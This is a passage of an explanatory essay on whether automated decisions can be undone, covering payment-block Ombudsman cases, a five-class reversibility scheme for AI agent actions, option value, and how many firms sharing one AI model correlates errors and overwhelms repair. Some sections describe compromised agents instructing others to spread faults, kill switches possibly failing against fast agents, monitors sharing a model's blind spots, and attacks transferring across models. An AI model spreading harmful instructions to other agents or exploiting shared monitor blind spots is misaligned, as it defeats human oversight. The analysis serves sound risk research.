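# Effective reversibility: when automated decisions can still be undone, and how reliance on one shared model can remove that option

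## What it means for an automated decision to be reversible

Banks, insurers and public agencies now use software for many decisions that their staff used to make, such as whether to release a payment, accept a claim or stop a benefit. Some of these decisions will be wrong, and a decision is reversible if someone can put it right afterwards. People easily overestimate reversibility, because an operator may have full authority to overturn a decision even when nobody can undo its effects.

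A blocked bank payment shows this on a small scale. In July 2025 Mrs K, a NatWest customer, took her children by taxi to a private seller's house to buy a car for £13,000. The payment failed, and she went home without the car. When she tried again that evening, the bank's fraud alert process blocked two transfers, and by then it was too late to reach the fraud team. She got through the next morning, and the bank released the money shortly after ten. The payment was genuine, so the block was a mistake, but in its decision on her complaint the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service held that NatWest was justified in making it.

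Releasing the payment undid the block, so the purchase could go ahead. The £69 for taxi fares and the £100 for distress and inconvenience compensated her for things the bank could not undo, such as the sleepless night she described.

The loss that cannot be undone can be much larger. In April 2024 HSBC refused a transfer of just over £70,000 that another customer, Ms B, needed to complete the purchase of a commercial property. She had answered the security questions correctly, but the bank's records were wrong. An agent refused the transfer by telephone because of the bad data, so the decision was only partly automated. The Financial Ombudsman Service ordered HSBC to refund £1,070 of wasted costs and pay £750 for stress and disappointment. It awarded nothing towards the £25,000 she estimated as her share of the property's rise in value, because nobody had yet made that profit, the loss was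 somewhat remote, and her business partner had bought the whole property himself with her agreement. Correcting the records could not put her back into the purchase. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Blocks on payments mean that Tesh and Iona lost out* describes a similar outcome for a couple who missed an investment deadline because of account restrictions. They received compensation for poor service but none for the missed gain.

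Effective reversibility is the practical ability to detect a wrong decision and restore or compensate for its effects before they become final, at a bearable cost. This is a working definition, since the phrase has no agreed origin or meaning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on how far to automate software security, similarly defines reversibility as whether, and how quickly, someone can undo an action. It ranks reversibility above every other criterion for automating because it turns an error into a cost. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises a weaker definition from classical AI planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the initial state. That definition requires only that a path back exists, but for Ms B it mattered at least as much that someone find it before completion day.

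### Four things people call undoing

Cancelling an action means stopping it before it takes effect. An action can be cancelled only until a moment called the commit, a term from databases. If a bank holds a transfer for an hour before sending it, the customer has an hour to cancel.

Restoring means returning whatever the decision changed to its previous state, as when an administrator puts back an earlier copy of a file. Engineers use the term "undo window" for the time during which cancelling or restoring still works.

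Compensating means making up for an effect that nobody can undo. The Financial Ombudsman Service's rules distinguish this from restoration. In a 2025 decision about a delayed car payment, the service explained that it tries to put customers back in the position they would have been in without the mistake, and may also award compensation. Software engineers have a similar idea, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces to the "saga" pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. In that pattern, each step of a long transaction has a matching step that offsets it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, although the recipient has still read the notification.

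Withdrawing a system's power to act protects future cases but does not repair past ones. If NatWest had switched off its fraud filter the morning after Mrs K's trip, it would not have changed what happened to her the evening before. Withdrawal may also be hard for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents that work faster than people can follow and that interact with other agents. The paper presents this as an argument about what could happen.

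Confusing these remedies leads operators to think they have more protection than they do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a software release, and cancelling a tool's operation does not remove data it has already copied. It is especially easy to mistake restoring an agent's memory for undoing its actions. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always return to an earlier state by deleting the most recent part, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which an operator can only partly undo. If an operator restores an agent to its state from an hour ago, the agent may have no record of an email it has sent since then, even though the recipients are already replying to it.

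### When exact restoration is possible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's intervention. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can satisfy the first requirement without satisfying the other two, so a vendor's complete logging does not prove that mistakes are recoverable.

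Payments easily meet the requirement about records, because banks keep ledgers, but they often fail the one about outsiders. In the case of the delayed car payment, HSBC's staff assured the buyer that the money was on its way, and the dealer let him take the car. The money did not arrive, and the buyer says that when he chased the bank again, the dealer was already coming to take the car back. HSBC released the payment the next day and the couple kept the car, but the dealer had been acting on the bank's error for some hours, and the bank could not undo that by correcting its ledger.

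Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to define five classes of AI agent actions, and suggest a rule for each on how freely the agent may act.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Reading rows from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The actor can write back a recorded prior state, and no outsider has observed the change | Saving a version of a project in Git, a version-control program | Act, then notify |
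| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can later delete | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices | Sending content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored copy | Never act alone |

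An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an action the scheme does not cover counts as R4. The class also depends on circumstances. For example, overwriting a private file can move down to R1 if the operator first saves a copy and confirms that it was saved.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, drawn from 20 software servers. Of these, 333 only read and 203 can change something. Among the 203, they labelled 115 as R4 and only 31 as R1 (restorable). These are draft judgments about what tools can do, made with AI help, so they do not measure how often agents in service do irreversible things. A check of 150 labels suggests how much they depend on assumptions. Sufi reviewed them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of his 148 completed ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Only one of the 31 tools drafted as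 restorable kept that label. One co-author's assisted review cannot settle which set is right. The disagreements were partly about who might be watching and who could perform the recovery, which depend on the workplace and cannot be determined from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi also found exceptions to some labels in their own recovery tests.

The classes also apply only once somebody has noticed the mistake. A restorable action stays restorable only while the saved copy exists and outsiders have not yet reacted. The correction time, which is the time needed to find the error, decide what to do and undo the effects, must fit inside that window. The classes do not measure harm either, since a compensable action can hurt someone badly before the compensation arrives.

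### Why the ability to undo has value

Economists worked out what the ability to reverse a decision is worth before anyone applied the idea to software. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper the same year, studied choices that permanently alter something whose future value is uncertain, such as an ecosystem. The usual cost-benefit rule is to go ahead if the expected gains exceed the expected losses. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses a two-period model to show why that rule fails when the change is permanent and better information is coming. Preserving the ecosystem now lets a planner use that information to decide whether to develop it later, while developing it now removes that choice.

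The same reasoning applies to an automated system. Suppose that a deployment earns 10 this year, and that next year it will either earn 40 or lose 60, with equal chance. If the firm can see which it will be and withdraw the system before the loss, at no cost, the bad outcome counts as zero:

10 + ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 30

If the firm cannot withdraw it, the expected value is

10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 = 0

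The system and the odds are the same in both cases, so the difference of 30 comes entirely from being able to stop in time. How reliably the firm notices a coming loss matters just as much. If it notices only half the time, the value falls to 15. If it notices less than a third of the time, it does better to always shut the system down after the first year and keep the 10.

A firm that could never withdraw the system might still be able to wait. If it could learn next year's outcome without deploying, it would give up this year's 10, deploy only in the good case and expect 20, compared with zero from deploying immediately. Traeger distinguishes two measures of this gain. The quasi-option value, developed by Arrow, Fisher and Henry and later Hanemann, is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. The option value that Dixit and Pindyck defined in 1994, by analogy with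 financial options, is the value added by being free to choose now or later instead of now or never. Both equal 20 here, but they differ when deploying immediately is already expected to be profitable. If first-year earnings were 25 instead of 10, deploying immediately would be worth 15. The quasi-option value would still be 20, but Dixit and Pindyck's measure would fall to 5, the difference between the value of waiting and the value of deploying immediately.

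The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* states that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty. Some faults in automated systems come to light only in use, so a firm learns much more about them by deploying the system in a form it can still withdraw than by waiting.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies the argument directly to AI. Li describes "consequential irreversibility", in which an action that consists only of keystrokes, such as publishing a sentence or executing a trade, has legal or financial consequences that nobody can undo. Li also claims that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early, because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. That seems right to me only as a warning about badly specified systems, which leave the later choice out of the calculation. The careful planner in Traeger's model also maximises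 expected value, but it waits when waiting is better because its calculation includes what it will learn.

### What a shared model is

So far each decision has had one decision-maker, who could correct it. But many organisations now rely on the same AI model, a trained program that turns an input, such as payment details, into an output, such as a fraud score or a written recommendation. Shared model dependence means that many separate decision-makers rely on one model or on models derived from it.

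Organisations usually come to rely on the same model without planning to. Training a large general-purpose model costs more than most of them could justify, so a small number of developers do it and the rest rent access, sending each case over the internet to the developer's servers and receiving an answer. Others buy a finished product, such as a tool for sorting insurance claims, from a vendor that rents the model behind it, and they may never learn which model that is. Others download a model that its developer has released and adjust it with their own data. The adjusted version has a new name and behaves somewhat differently, but it may keep weaknesses of the original. Each of these choices can be sensible for the organisation that makes it, but together they can leave a hospital, a lender and a city office relying on the same model.

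This dependence matters for reversibility because people often recover from a bad decision by going to someone else. When Halifax returned a couple's genuine cheque unpaid in 2025, the payee refused to take another from them, and the Financial Ombudsman Service records that the couple sent the money through a third party instead. This fallback worked because whoever handled the second payment did not repeat Halifax's refusal. The Ombudsman Service's decision does not identify the software involved. If every bank available to the couple had screened payments with the same model, and that model had wrongly flagged theirs, the second payment could have failed too.

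## How dependence on one model can make many decisions irreversible together

Going elsewhere, as Halifax's customers did, works because when one institution is wrong, most of the others are usually right and have time to help. Sharing a model can remove that protection even if each institution's error rate stays the same.

### How much protection numbers give

Suppose N lenders value the same property, each with some error. Let s² be the variance of each lender's error, which measures how widely the error spreads around its average. Let r be the correlation between two lenders' errors, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

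The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Here there are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, with an average covariance of rs². Dividing the sum by N to get the average error divides its variance by N², so the variance of the average error is

[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + rs²

The term (1 − r)s²/N comes from the errors that lenders do not share. It shrinks as more lenders join, because one lender's overvaluation offsets another's undervaluation. The term rs² comes from the correlation between lenders' errors. It does not contain N, so it is the risk floor, the part of total risk that remains however many lenders there are.

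If s² is 1 and r is 0.3, the variance is 0.37 for ten lenders, 0.307 for a hundred and 0.3007 for a thousand. Three or four independent lenders would also bring it down to about 0.3, so the thousand lenders reduce the variance only about as much as three or four independent ones would. Finding the value of r for real AI models takes experiments, which a later section covers.

This is ordinary statistics, and it would apply equally to a thousand clerks who learned from the same manual. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the problem of many decision-makers using one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises the 2021 model. Two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate public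 one. Under some plausible assumptions, there is always a public algorithm good enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms had kept their own. This is because two independent rankings contain more information than one. So firms can end up sharing an algorithm through sensible individual choices, and none gains by leaving first.

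### Common shocks and contagion

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) derive a similar floor for a fleet, their word for a population of agents. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative. In their second chapter, each agent causes some harm unrelated to the others', and all the agents are exposed to a common shock, such as a bad update to the shared model or an input that defeats every copy's safeguards. They measure risk by expected shortfall, here the average harm in the worst 5% of cases.

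In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, an agent's own harm averages 0.15 and the common shock adds 1 to it in 3% of episodes, so the expected harm is 0.18. In a very large fleet, the agents' own harms average out to 0.15 in every episode. The worst 5% of episodes include all of the 3% in which the shock occurs. Average harm is therefore 1.15 in three-fifths of these worst episodes and 0.15 in the rest, which gives an overall average of 0.75. Their simulation of 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Adding agents does not lower this figure. Without the common shock, the worst cases would move closer to the average as the fleet grew.

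Nagaraj and Lee also calculate a floor for harms that nobody can undo. In their example, it is 0.304 when the whole fleet is exposed to the shock and 0.157 when only half is. Preventing the harmful action lowers the floor too. Detection does not, because they label these harms irreversible from the start and assume that detection comes only after the action. In discussing the equivalent result for a single agent, they accept that it weakens if a reviewer can block some of the actions first. The theorem describes how large irreversible losses can be across a fleet, but it does not explain how a reversible decision becomes irreversible.

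Errors can also bunch because one agent passes a fault to the next, for example through a shared tool or login. Nagaraj and Lee treat this like an epidemic. If an agent has links to c others on average, and a fault crosses each link with probability q, the branching ratio is cq. Below 1, an outbreak dies out after a few agents. Above 1, it can reach a fraction S of the fleet, however large the fleet is, where

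S = 1 − e^(−cqS)

At a branching ratio of 1.2 this fraction is 31%, and at 2 it is about 80%. A few extra connections can therefore turn a fault that one team could fix into one that affects nearly a third of the fleet. At a ratio of 2, dividing the fleet into four isolated segments limits an outbreak to about 20% of the fleet, provided it starts in only one segment. Using different models also helps, because an attack written for one model often fails on another.

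Running agents on different models gives less protection if the agents can give each other instructions. A compromised agent can ask another to do something harmful, and a plausible request may work on any model. Nagaraj and Lee show that a ratio of 0.8 through technical links and 0.4 through such requests can add up to 1.2, which makes an outbreak possible even though each ratio is below 1. This assumes that an agent that acts on such a request then spreads the fault through both channels. If it can pass on only the request, the ratios do not add, and an outbreak needs one of them to exceed 1.

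They find a floor even for agents that run on entirely different models, if the agents defer to each other more under stress. They call this assumption a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it. In the nearest evidence they cite, a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), language models followed their own information more often than human professionals did. This is mildly reassuring, although instructions to maximise profit made the models more inclined to follow the crowd.

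### From correlated errors to lost reversibility

Correlated errors can still be reversible. If a hundred lenders all make wrong decisions in the morning, they can correct them by the evening if enough people are available. The errors become irreversible when they exceed some limit on correction.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 lenders each have a system failure on 1% of days, and the engineers they share can repair ten failures a day before the effects become final. On average there is one failure a day, whether or not the lenders share a model. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten on the same day is about 6 in a billion, or one such day in more than 400,000 years. If all the lenders depend on one model, their systems all fail together on one day in 100, and the engineers cannot repair 90 of the failures in time.

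Most markets probably fall between these two cases. The table divides the lenders equally among several unrelated models. Each model fails on 1% of days, and when it does, all the lenders using it fail too.

| Models in use | Lenders on each | Days with more than ten failures | Average failures per day not repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 20 | About 1 in 20 | 0.51 |
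| 10 | 10 | About 1 in 230 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 5 | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 1 | About 6 in a billion | Almost none |

Moving from one model to five makes overloaded days about five times as common, although each is much less severe. The big improvement comes at ten models, when the failure of any one model no longer exceeds what the engineers can repair in a day. The variance formula does not show this threshold, because variance falls smoothly, by 80% between one model and five. A regulator could not tell from the average correlation alone whether errors would stay reversible, and would also need to know how many customers the largest model has and how many repairs the engineers can make in a day.

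A shared fault can become final if repair capacity runs out, the fallback also fails, the people checking notice too late, or others have already acted on the wrong result.

### Repair capacity runs out

If all 100 lenders' recovery plans rely on the same vendor's helpline or the same few contractors, the plans cannot all work on the same day, though each might work perfectly in a drill. Even if the effects took three days to become final instead of one, the engineers could get through only 30 lenders, and the other 70 would still miss the undo window.

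This also affects how to classify individual actions. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a mistake that a refund can fix is compensable when one customer needs the refund, but it may not be when 100,000 need one in the same week, because the cost and delay then depend on everyone else's claims.

Nagaraj and Lee also propose a measure of safety that captures part of this. It subtracts the harm that safeguards could prevent or reverse in time from the harm that agents could do in a given situation. In their example, the agents can do 1 unit of harm at full reach and the safeguards can absorb 1.5. In calm conditions, only 0.3 of the agents' reach is active and the safeguards work fully, so the safeguards can absorb 1.2 units more than the agents can do. For stress, the example multiplies the agents' full reach by 2.2, and the safeguards work at only 40% because reviewers have more cases than they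 can handle. The possible harm then exceeds what the safeguards can absorb by 1.6 units, although nobody has removed a safeguard. Nagaraj and Lee chose these weights to illustrate the idea, so the numbers don't measure how quickly real review teams become overloaded.

### The fallback runs on the same model

A person wrongly rejected by one lender can apply to another. Cohen and colleagues study the value of trying again, using the probability that all the available models get the same case wrong. If three lenders each have a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is 1 in 1,000. If they use the same model, the chance is still 1 in 10.

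Cohen and colleagues then ask whether lenders that share one dataset could train separate models that fail on different people. That depends on the cause of the mistake. If it comes from the randomness that training usually involves, training again may produce a model that gets the case right. If the data contain nobody like the applicant, training again on the same data will not help much. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case more data is necessary, and that the amount required grows with the logarithm of how rare joint failure has to be. Lowering the chance of joint failure to 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 would therefore take roughly twice as large an increase in data.

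Their theorems concern models that give yes-or-no answers, and they do not discuss undoing decisions. But the same reasoning applies to an organisation choosing a fallback. A model from another vendor may have learned from much the same data and may fail on the same cases. An outage can also disable both products at once if they send their requests to the same provider.

### The staff have lost the skill to take over

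Trained staff are less likely to share a model's errors, but they are a useful fallback only while they stay in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) build this into a model of a financial market where investment firms can rely on AI signals or human judgment. Human errors are independent, but all users of the AI signals share an error that does not average out as more traders join. Managers risk losing their jobs if they depart from what their peers do and then perform worse. When this career pressure rises past a threshold, a mix of AI and human judgment is no longer stable in the market, and AI use jumps to a much higher level.

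In the meantime human judgment gets worse. A manager's knowledge fades over time and is renewed only by the cases the manager works through without AI. Meng and Chen approximate this by letting the variance of human errors grow in each period by the factor

1 + κd

where d is the manager's reliance on AI, from 0 to 1, and κ is the rate at which skill is lost. If career pressure later falls back to its old level, the firms do not return to human judgment, because human judgment is now worth less than when they left it. The pressure has to fall further before they switch back, and the gap grows with κ and with the time spent relying on AI. This is hysteresis, which means that removing a cause does not by itself undo its effect. Meng and Chen report that in their simulation the move to an AI-dominated market takes about 8 years and the move back more than 15.

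These are properties of a simulated market, and nobody has observed them in a real one. The 8-year figure is also hard to interpret. Meng and Chen link it to an experiment in which the share of firms using AI started at 10% and reached only about 40% in 20 simulated years, which they accept is short of a full monoculture. Their data on real shareholdings show that the portfolios of large US investors became slightly more similar after 2016, which is evidence about convergence but not skill. The rate of skill loss also looks high. They set κ at 0.02, so with full reliance on AI the variance of human errors doubles in 35 periods. Each period is about one trading day, so if the formula applies unchanged, professionals would lose half their precision in under two months.

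Meng and Chen also claim that there would be no hysteresis without skill loss. That is hard to reconcile with their own result that the mixed market and the AI-dominated market are both stable over a range of career pressure. If pressure fell just below the threshold, a market that was already AI-dominated would stay that way, because no firm would want to switch back alone. If so, retraining staff would remove only part of the hysteresis, and firms would also need some way to switch back together.

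Staff can lose skill even at a firm that shares its model with no other firm, but that firm can hire experienced people from its competitors. If the whole industry has relied on automation for a decade, there may be hardly anyone left to hire.

### The checker makes the same mistake

Many organisations now use one AI system to check another. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that this can go wrong in two ways. Agents built on similar models may be vulnerable to the same inputs, and agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently, resulting in a false consensus. The report is a guide to possible failures for organisations that run several agents, and it does not estimate how common these failures are.

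Suppose a model makes 100 errors and an independent checker catches nine in ten of them, so 10 get through. If 60 of those errors come from a blind spot that the checker shares, it misses all 60 and catches 36 of the other 40, so 64 get through. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot reduces this only to about 60. Detection therefore has a risk floor too, and Nagaraj and Lee report a similar one for systems that monitor a fleet.

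Reversibility depends mostly on how soon an error is found. An error that passes the automated check is usually discovered weeks or months later, through a customer's complaint or an audit, and by then the undo window may have closed. A shared model can also make errors harder to notice. Managers at a lender that starts rejecting twice as many applicants as its competitors will suspect their software, but if every lender's rejections double at once, they may conclude that the applicants have changed.

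### Other people have acted on the result

An output that others have relied on is harder to take back, as with the delayed car payment. A shared model can multiply the number of people who rely on a mistake. Suppose most lenders in a city use the same valuation model, and it overvalues flats by 10%. Buyers pay the higher prices, sellers use the money to buy other homes, and valuers treat the new sales as evidence of what flats are worth. Cancelling the loans would hurt sellers who did nothing wrong. A second lender with a different model might have warned a buyer by giving a lower valuation, but lenders that share the model all confirm the mistake, so it is reasonable for buyers to act on it.

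The closest formal treatment is an equation in Meng and Chen's market model, in which wrong prices change the value of the asset itself, for example by affecting a company's borrowing costs. They estimate that about 28% of the gap between price and value passes into value. If an asset is worth 100 and its price falls to 90 by mistake, its value then drops to 97.2, so returning the price to 100 would be a new error. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their estimate may partly reflect traders learning about the asset in the ordinary way. Their model also leaves out people who relied on the wrong price and would lose from its correction. It therefore supports the claim that a shared error can change the value to be restored, but the claim that reversal would harm third parties rests on individual cases and on reasoning like that about the flats.

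### The case for a single model

A single model can also be easier to correct than a hundred. The lender example doesn't account for this because it counts one repair per lender. If the fault is in the shared model and one fix gets every lender working again, the engineers have one repair to make on the bad day instead of 100. Over a year they would make three or four repairs, compared with about 365 for 100 independent systems. In that case, repairs to the shared model would never exceed the engineers' capacity.

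Faults may also be found sooner when lenders share a model. Suppose a fault wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000, and an analyst needs ten examples to recognise the pattern. A lender with 1,000 applicants a day would take about 100 days to collect them. A provider that received reports from 100 such lenders would have them in about a day. The provider could also spread the cost of testing across its customers, and so afford more testing than any one of them could.

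Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination and other problems in hiring might be easier to detect and remove when every firm uses the same algorithm, because the outcome then follows directly from that algorithm's ranking. When firms use different algorithms, the outcome also depends on things like the order in which they hire.

Another of their arguments also applies to correction, although they present it as a point about inequality over time. Suppose that two firms each hire one of three candidates. One firm's algorithm ranks them A, B, C and the other's ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs and B is left out. Reversing both rankings gives the same result. If the firms share one algorithm, changing who is ranked last always changes who is left out. A correction to a shared algorithm therefore reliably reaches the people it is meant to help, while corrections to several algorithms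 can cancel out.

Most of Hedden and Raghavan's other arguments concern fairness. Critics worry that one algorithm could shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job either way, and that the runner-up at one firm is first in line at the next. They also doubt that fairness requires giving every candidate some chance of being hired. These arguments do not address whether anyone can correct a wrong rejection. The reply about fixed numbers also does not apply to many automated decisions, since a fraud filter that wrongly blocks one payment does not release another to compensate. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, a person is more likely to find a job when the firms use different algorithms. They also discuss agency, meaning whether a shared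 algorithm makes it harder for people to improve their prospects or easier to game the system. They find considerations on both sides, but these have little to do with undoing decisions.

Hedden and Raghavan partly agree with the critics about accuracy, because several independent algorithms bring more information to a decision than one algorithm of the same quality. But someone could combine the independent algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, and it could do at least as well as the separate ones, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical. The combined algorithm would make fewer mistakes, so there would be less to undo. If every firm adopted it, however, a person it wrongly rejected would have no other firm to turn to.

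One repair to a shared model can correct future decisions for everyone who uses it, but whether it can undo past decisions depends on how far their effects have spread. If a shared filter has wrongly held 100,000 payments and the banks still have the money, one instruction might release them all, and good central records would make the cases easy to find. Once the sellers have sold to someone else, each case needs its own remedy, and the limit on daily repairs applies again. The repair may also fail to reach organisations that downloaded the model and modified it. A shared repair channel can also spread a bad update to every customer. Installing updates in stages reduces this risk, but the customers who update last keep the original fault for longer.

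## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same mistakes

The protection a second lender or checker gives depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the first one's, which is r in the formula for the risk floor. When two lenders use the same model on the same applicant, r is close to 1, but its value is less obvious when they use different models. If models from different companies also fail on the same cases, a market with ten vendors may offer little more chance of a correct second opinion than a market with one. Researchers have looked for shared errors in exam answers, trading decisions, computer programs and forecasts.

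### Exam answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models using answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on the 71-model leaderboard, compared with 33% if each model had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

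Random picking is a low standard, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. The figures also don't measure how often both models are wrong. That matters more to someone who needs a second opinion, because an applicant whom two lenders wrongly reject has no loan even if their reasons differ.

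Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for chance. It builds on an older one called error consistency:

k = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time instead of 10%. Goel and colleagues' version also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

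Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for shared developers. Goel and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose because the better models were failing only on the hardest questions, but similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. They do not claim to know the cause.

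Models whose mistakes are more similar can still be wrong together less often if they are more accurate. Two models that are each 70% accurate and make mistakes independently are both wrong on 9% of questions, while the two similar models in the example above are both wrong on only 5.5%. A customer would do better with the similar pair, but would gain less from asking the second model after the first had failed.

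Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then used the scores to simulate hiring by firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants in unrelated ways, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would interview the same people. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion but still left far more than unrelated rankings would. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job and rightly rejected.

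In a second simulation, where each firm hired one person and each person took one job, the shared model had one advantage. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because those at the top of the common ranking could choose among many offers. This doesn't help a good applicant whom the ranking puts too low.

### Which models share errors

An organisation that wants a fallback will often buy a second model from a different company. Kim and colleagues' data suggest that this helps a little. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points.

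Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the firm Writer, palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A buyer who kept one as a fallback for the other would have received the same wrong answer on almost all of those questions.

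In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on decisions instead of exam questions. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the orders. They then estimated how strongly each model's orders followed the gap between price and value, and treated that part as useful trading. Finally, they compared the part of the orders that the gap didn't explain across all 21 pairs of models.

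Pairs of more capable models shared more of this unexplained behaviour. The result held whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with an exam benchmark (p < 0.001) or with users' votes between rival answers (p = 0.001). Having the same provider made no significant difference (p = 0.28 and p = 0.39).

The experiment also measured a risk floor. The unexplained behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010, which corresponds to an r of about 0.48 in the formula. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore do only about as well as two independent ones.

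This floor can include sensible behaviour as well as mistakes. If every model sensibly buys less when volatility is high, that counts as shared unexplained behaviour because the gap does not account for it. Ross and colleagues accept that such behaviour can be well reasoned. They also point out that better models may have less unexplained behaviour, so a higher correlation does not always mean a higher floor.

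Their result on capability agrees with the two studies from 2025, but it is weaker than the p-values suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can shift many observations at once. The result on providers is weaker still. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, although the experiment used seven. Any seven of those eight contain only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found. It is also too few to support the firm conclusion Ross and colleagues draw, that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

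Shared training material may explain why models from different companies make the same errors. Many developers train a model partly on the outputs of a stronger one, known as the teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested how this affects models' resistance to deliberate attack. They estimated how many different attacks it takes to defeat every model in a group, so a low number means the models share weaknesses.

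| Group | Before | After training on one teacher's outputs | After training on a second teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

After researchers trained a group of ten small models with a common teacher, the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' average individual resistance fell by only 5%. Testing each model separately would have missed most of the change. This is better evidence about causes than a leaderboard can give, because the researchers changed the training themselves. But they compared the same groups before and after, so extra training of any kind, rather than the common teacher, may explain part of the effect. Vulnerability to attack also differs from ordinary error, although an attacker who can defeat many systems at once could overload the people who repair them.

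### Trading on the same false information

Ross and colleagues then tested how similar behaviour affects a market by simulating 100 rounds of trading in one asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were copies of a single AI model, and the rest were "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

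Replacing noise traders with AI traders steadily reduced the tracking error. Each AI trader saw a signal of the asset's value and traded towards it. Because the models were right, their correlated trades moved the price in the right direction. When AI traders made up the whole market, the tracking error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which responded most strongly to the gap between price and value, and about 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded more cautiously.

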